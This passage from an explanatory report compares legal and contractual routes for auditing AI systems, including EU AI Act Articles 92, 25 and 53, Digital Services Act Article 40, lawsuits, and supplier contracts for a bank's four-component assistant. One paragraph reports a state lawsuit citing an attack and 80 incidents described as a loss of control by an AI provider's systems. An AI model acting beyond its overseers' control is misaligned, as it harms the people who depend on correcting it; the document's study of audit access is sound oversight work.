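Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model, such as the language model in the bank's assistant. The Office can do this to check the provider's compliance when the provider's documents are not enough, or to investigate risks serious enough to matter across the EU. The Commission can require access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts. This power has applied since 2 August 2026. A provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

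In principle, this power could give public investigators much deeper access than OpenAI's assessors have, and the company could not choose the investigators. But it applies to one provider's model, so the AI Office might find that the bank's language model reliably mentions the penalty for early withdrawal and never learn that another supplier's filter deletes it.

**Sharing information between suppliers.** Article 25 comes closest to addressing the bank's problem. A company that sells an AI system for a use the Act classes as high-risk must have a written agreement with each component supplier. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the company needs to meet its legal duties, which include testing the finished system. Free and open-source components are mostly exempt, but general-purpose models are not.

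The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The bank's loan program would therefore be covered from December 2027. Its website assistant probably would not, because explaining the terms of a savings account is not on the list. For the assistant, the bank can rely only on a weaker duty in Article 53, which requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them. This would give the bank some information about one of the assistant's four components.

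Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers at research organisations apply to a national regulator for internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers have to be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and study risks to society that the Act covers, such as effects on elections. If the regulator approves the application, it orders the company to provide the data. The company can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data, or if releasing them would endanger security or trade secrets. The detailed rules came into force in October 2025.

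Article 40 could greatly improve audits like those of X and TikTok. Researchers could ask for records of what the platform recommended to real users, instead of inferring what people see from accounts that never click on anything. The Article also requires platforms to explain to regulators how their recommendation systems work. But someone still has to check that the records are complete, and the Article does not apply to banks.

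Lawsuits are another way to get records. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the case goes ahead, a court could order OpenAI to produce documents that no assessor has seen. The Facebook litigation suggests that this could take years and meet determined resistance.

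| Route | Who gets the information | Could it join up what several parties know? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded assessment | Outside assessors, and the public in part | Across teams in one company, if the assessors can talk to them |
| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission and its experts | Hardly, because it covers one provider's model |
| AI Act, Article 25 | The company that sells the whole system | Yes, from each supplier of a component |
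| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Approved researchers and regulators | Only if researchers combine data from several platforms |
| Lawsuit | The parties and the court | Yes, if the court orders several companies to produce records |

Article 25 is the only one of these designed to bring together what different suppliers know. But the parties must decide in advance what information is "necessary", and they may leave out a fact that later turns out to matter. For example, the old router's supplier probably would not have thought to mention that the router sent full account names. The information also goes to the company selling the system rather than to customers or researchers, so an outsider would still need access to that company.

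If the bank has enough bargaining power, it could ask for the same terms in its four supply contracts without waiting for a law to cover its assistant. The contracts could require each supplier to label every customer question with a shared reference number, keep records of its component's inputs and outputs for a year, and let the bank's auditor read those records and test the finished assistant. The auditor could then follow a single question through all four components.
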